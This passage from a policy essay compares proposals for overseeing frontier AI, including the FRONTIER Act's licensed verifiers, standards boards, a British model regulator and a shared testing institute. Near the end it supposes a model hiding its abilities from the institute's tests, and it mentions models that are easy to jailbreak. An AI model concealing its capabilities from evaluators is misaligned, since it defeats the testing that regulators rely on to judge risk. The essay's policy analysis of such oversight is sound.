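The FRONTIER Act would put a public official in charge. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among those who introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It went to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in September.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. Under an earlier proposal, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

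The heaviest duties would fall on developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier and give it access to records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each violation could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

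The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Verifiers would assess whether, given the developer's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how much medical progress would justify a chance of 50 deaths is a political judgement, and a private company seems a poor choice to make it.

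The credit-ratings comparison applies more strongly here than to an SRO, because a developer would choose its own verifier. If a verifier had three clients of equal size, losing one would cost it a third of its income. The bill provides for licensing and annual reports to Congress on verifiers' independence, but the government could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign rating agencies this way. The final law left the decision to the SEC, which never created the board.

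The FRONTIER Act also comes close to a split by objective in how it treats state law. States could no longer impose their own rules for transparency, audits or incident reporting on catastrophic AI risk, which would displace much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their power to regulate how people use AI. The Commerce Department would thus be mainly responsible for safety, while the states and existing federal enforcers would remain responsible for conduct.

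State attorneys general could opt in to receive safety reports and seek penalties under the act. An attorney general who also enforced consumer law could then spot an incident that was relevant to both the act and consumer law. The summary mentions no similar access for the FTC.

The act is also attractive to developers because it would be the only legal basis for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose. But the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to suspend an American model while still being responsible for promoting American AI.

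### Separating standards, tools and tests

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work by function instead of by objective. In their Council on Foreign Relations proposal, only funders outside the AI industry could pay for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would use those tools to carry out the evaluations.

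This would help with the ratings problem, because a company could pay for the equipment without funding the work of deciding what counts as a pass. It would also make results from different evaluators easier to compare. The companies would have to commit both money and access for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

The proposal addresses some conduct concerns more directly than the SRO plans do. It would protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, and its suggested evaluators include RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Such a team might notice that a filter that blocks weapons questions also stores too many private conversations. But the article does not explain who would order the developer to change the filter.

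Thomas also wants to divide the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by function. The staff who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would form the core of the body that supervises the SRO. They would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the technical body that now houses the Center. Standards, international work and evaluations of foreign models would remain at NIST.

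Moving the international work away from the testers would be useful, because the Center has been instructed to defend American companies against foreign rules. But the testers would still answer to the Commerce Secretary. They might also duplicate the SRO's own tests, although Thomas criticises a rival scheme for similar duplication.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would avoid creating a new agency because he argues that, after the *Slaughter* ruling, almost any federal AI regulator would work for the president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) instead proposes independent standards and professional auditors, modeled on accounting. Developers already publish safety frameworks and test results, but in his view they lack a common written standard and an independent party to check that they follow it.

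His precedent is the International Accounting Standards Committee, which the accounting profession set up in 1973. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

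The accounting profession made its standard-setters independent after the SEC refused to recognise their rules, and an AI board would need a similarly powerful agency to insist on its independence. Auditors can also fail, as Wirecard's did for years. They could check conduct as easily as safety if the standard covered both, but Gadinis does not propose this.

### A British regulator for models

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, proposes a new regulator for the most powerful models. Existing regulators would continue to oversee how people and businesses use AI. Ritchie would start by enforcing the voluntary promises developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including one to test models before release.

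Ritchie compares this with cars, where some rules cover driving and others require every manufacturer to fit seat belts. If a model is too easy to jailbreak, the government can ask its developer once to fix it, or ask thousands of businesses that use the model and cannot fix it.

This proposal divides the work by who can correct the fault, although it resembles a split between safety and conduct. Ritchie's examples of model-level harm include biological weapons and chatbots that start sexual conversations with children. A split by objective would normally give the second to the conduct regulator. Ritchie would give both to the model regulator, while existing authorities would remain responsible for duties such as honest advertising.

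A single new regulator could prevent many conflicts over retraining, because it alone would decide what a model had to do. But it would still face some of the conflict between the safety and conduct mandates internally. If complaints about children's chatbots filled its agenda, its work on weapons risks could suffer, much as the FSA's supervision of banks' soundness did.

Ritchie would keep AISI separate, with strict limits on what it could tell the regulator, so that developers would not fear sharing their concerns with the testers. But those limits might keep the regulator from hearing about a danger that government scientists had already found.

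### What the proposals leave out

The table shows which body would hold each mandate. "Not stated" means the proposal assigns the mandate to nobody, so existing law would presumably continue to apply.

| Proposal | Safety | Conduct | Matters that belong to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The commission | Not stated, though its powers could cover it | Probably a vote of its members |
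| Thomas's SRO | The SRO and its supervisor | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies | Not stated | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department and licensed verifiers | States and existing federal enforcers | State attorneys general may receive safety reports |
| Council on Foreign Relations article | Independent evaluators; no named enforcer | Privacy and rights assessments; no named enforcer | Evaluators work together |
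| Gadinis's standards board | The board and auditors | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ritchie's model regulator | The new regulator | Mostly existing regulators | The new regulator, if the fault is in the model |

A reasonable explanation for the gaps is that consumer and privacy laws already apply to AI companies, so most reformers start with the missing safety powers. OpenAI's June proposal, for example, called for compulsory testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. But adding a safety regulator to existing conduct regulators splits oversight even if nobody planned it. Without rules for sharing information and settling conflicts, the regulators would have to invent them during their first emergency.

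### One body with two arms

A government could instead put safety and conduct in separate arms of one regulator. Britain's FSA did this in its last year. Its two teams of supervisors made separate judgements about each bank or insurer and gave it separate lists of problems to fix. The arrangement was preparation for the FSA's abolition, so it provides little evidence of whether two arms would stay separate in the long run.

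The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates and, since 2014, has also supervised the euro area's largest banks. EU law requires separate staff for the two tasks. A Supervisory Board drafts decisions about banks, and each draft takes effect unless the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, objects within a set period of at most ten working days. The Council must give its reasons for any objection in writing.

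An AI regulator could adapt this procedure. Each arm would draft its own orders, and an order would take effect unless the chief objected in writing within, say, 24 hours. In an emergency the chief could still choose between a public warning and silence. But an overruled arm could show parliament the written objection, and the chief could not suppress an order by failing to respond.

The arms could share files without an information gateway and use the same laboratory. But if the chief could move money and staff between them, the safety arm might still shrink during years with few incidents. The separation would also do little to prevent political capture, because a minister who controlled the chief would have influence over both arms.

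### One institute for two regulators

Two regulators could also share a technical institute that tests models for both. This is a larger version of Ireland's plan, in which a central office lends experts to 13 authorities. It suits a country that can afford two regulators but cannot find enough people to staff two laboratories.

In an invented example, a country has 100 testers. In a normal month, safety work needs 70 of them and conduct work needs 20. Then a dangerous new technique appears, and safety work needs 95 for a month.

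| Arrangement | Safety testers missing | Conduct testers missing | Testers to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate laboratories with 70 and 30 staff | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared institute, safety always first | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Shared institute, 10 testers reserved for conduct | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The shared institute avoids wasted effort, but someone has to decide which regulator's work comes first. If the safety regulator controlled the institute's budget, the conduct regulator's work would probably always have to wait. Reserving a share of the budget for each regulator would prevent that, and an independent director could allocate the rest.

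Both regulators would also depend on the same tests. If the institute failed to notice that a model was hiding its abilities, neither regulator would have its own results to compare with the institute's. The conduct regulator could reduce this risk a little by studying products through ordinary customer accounts. For the most dangerous abilities, the institute might pay an outside team to repeat a sample of its tests.

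Ritchie's worry about frightening developers applies here too. The institute could address it by separating tests ordered by a regulator, which would receive the results, from research on models that developers volunteer. It would keep the research findings confidential unless they revealed an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for verifiers could apply. The law would have to define this exception before the institute accepted its first model, because a developer that expected confidentiality and then received a suspension order would be unlikely to volunteer another model.
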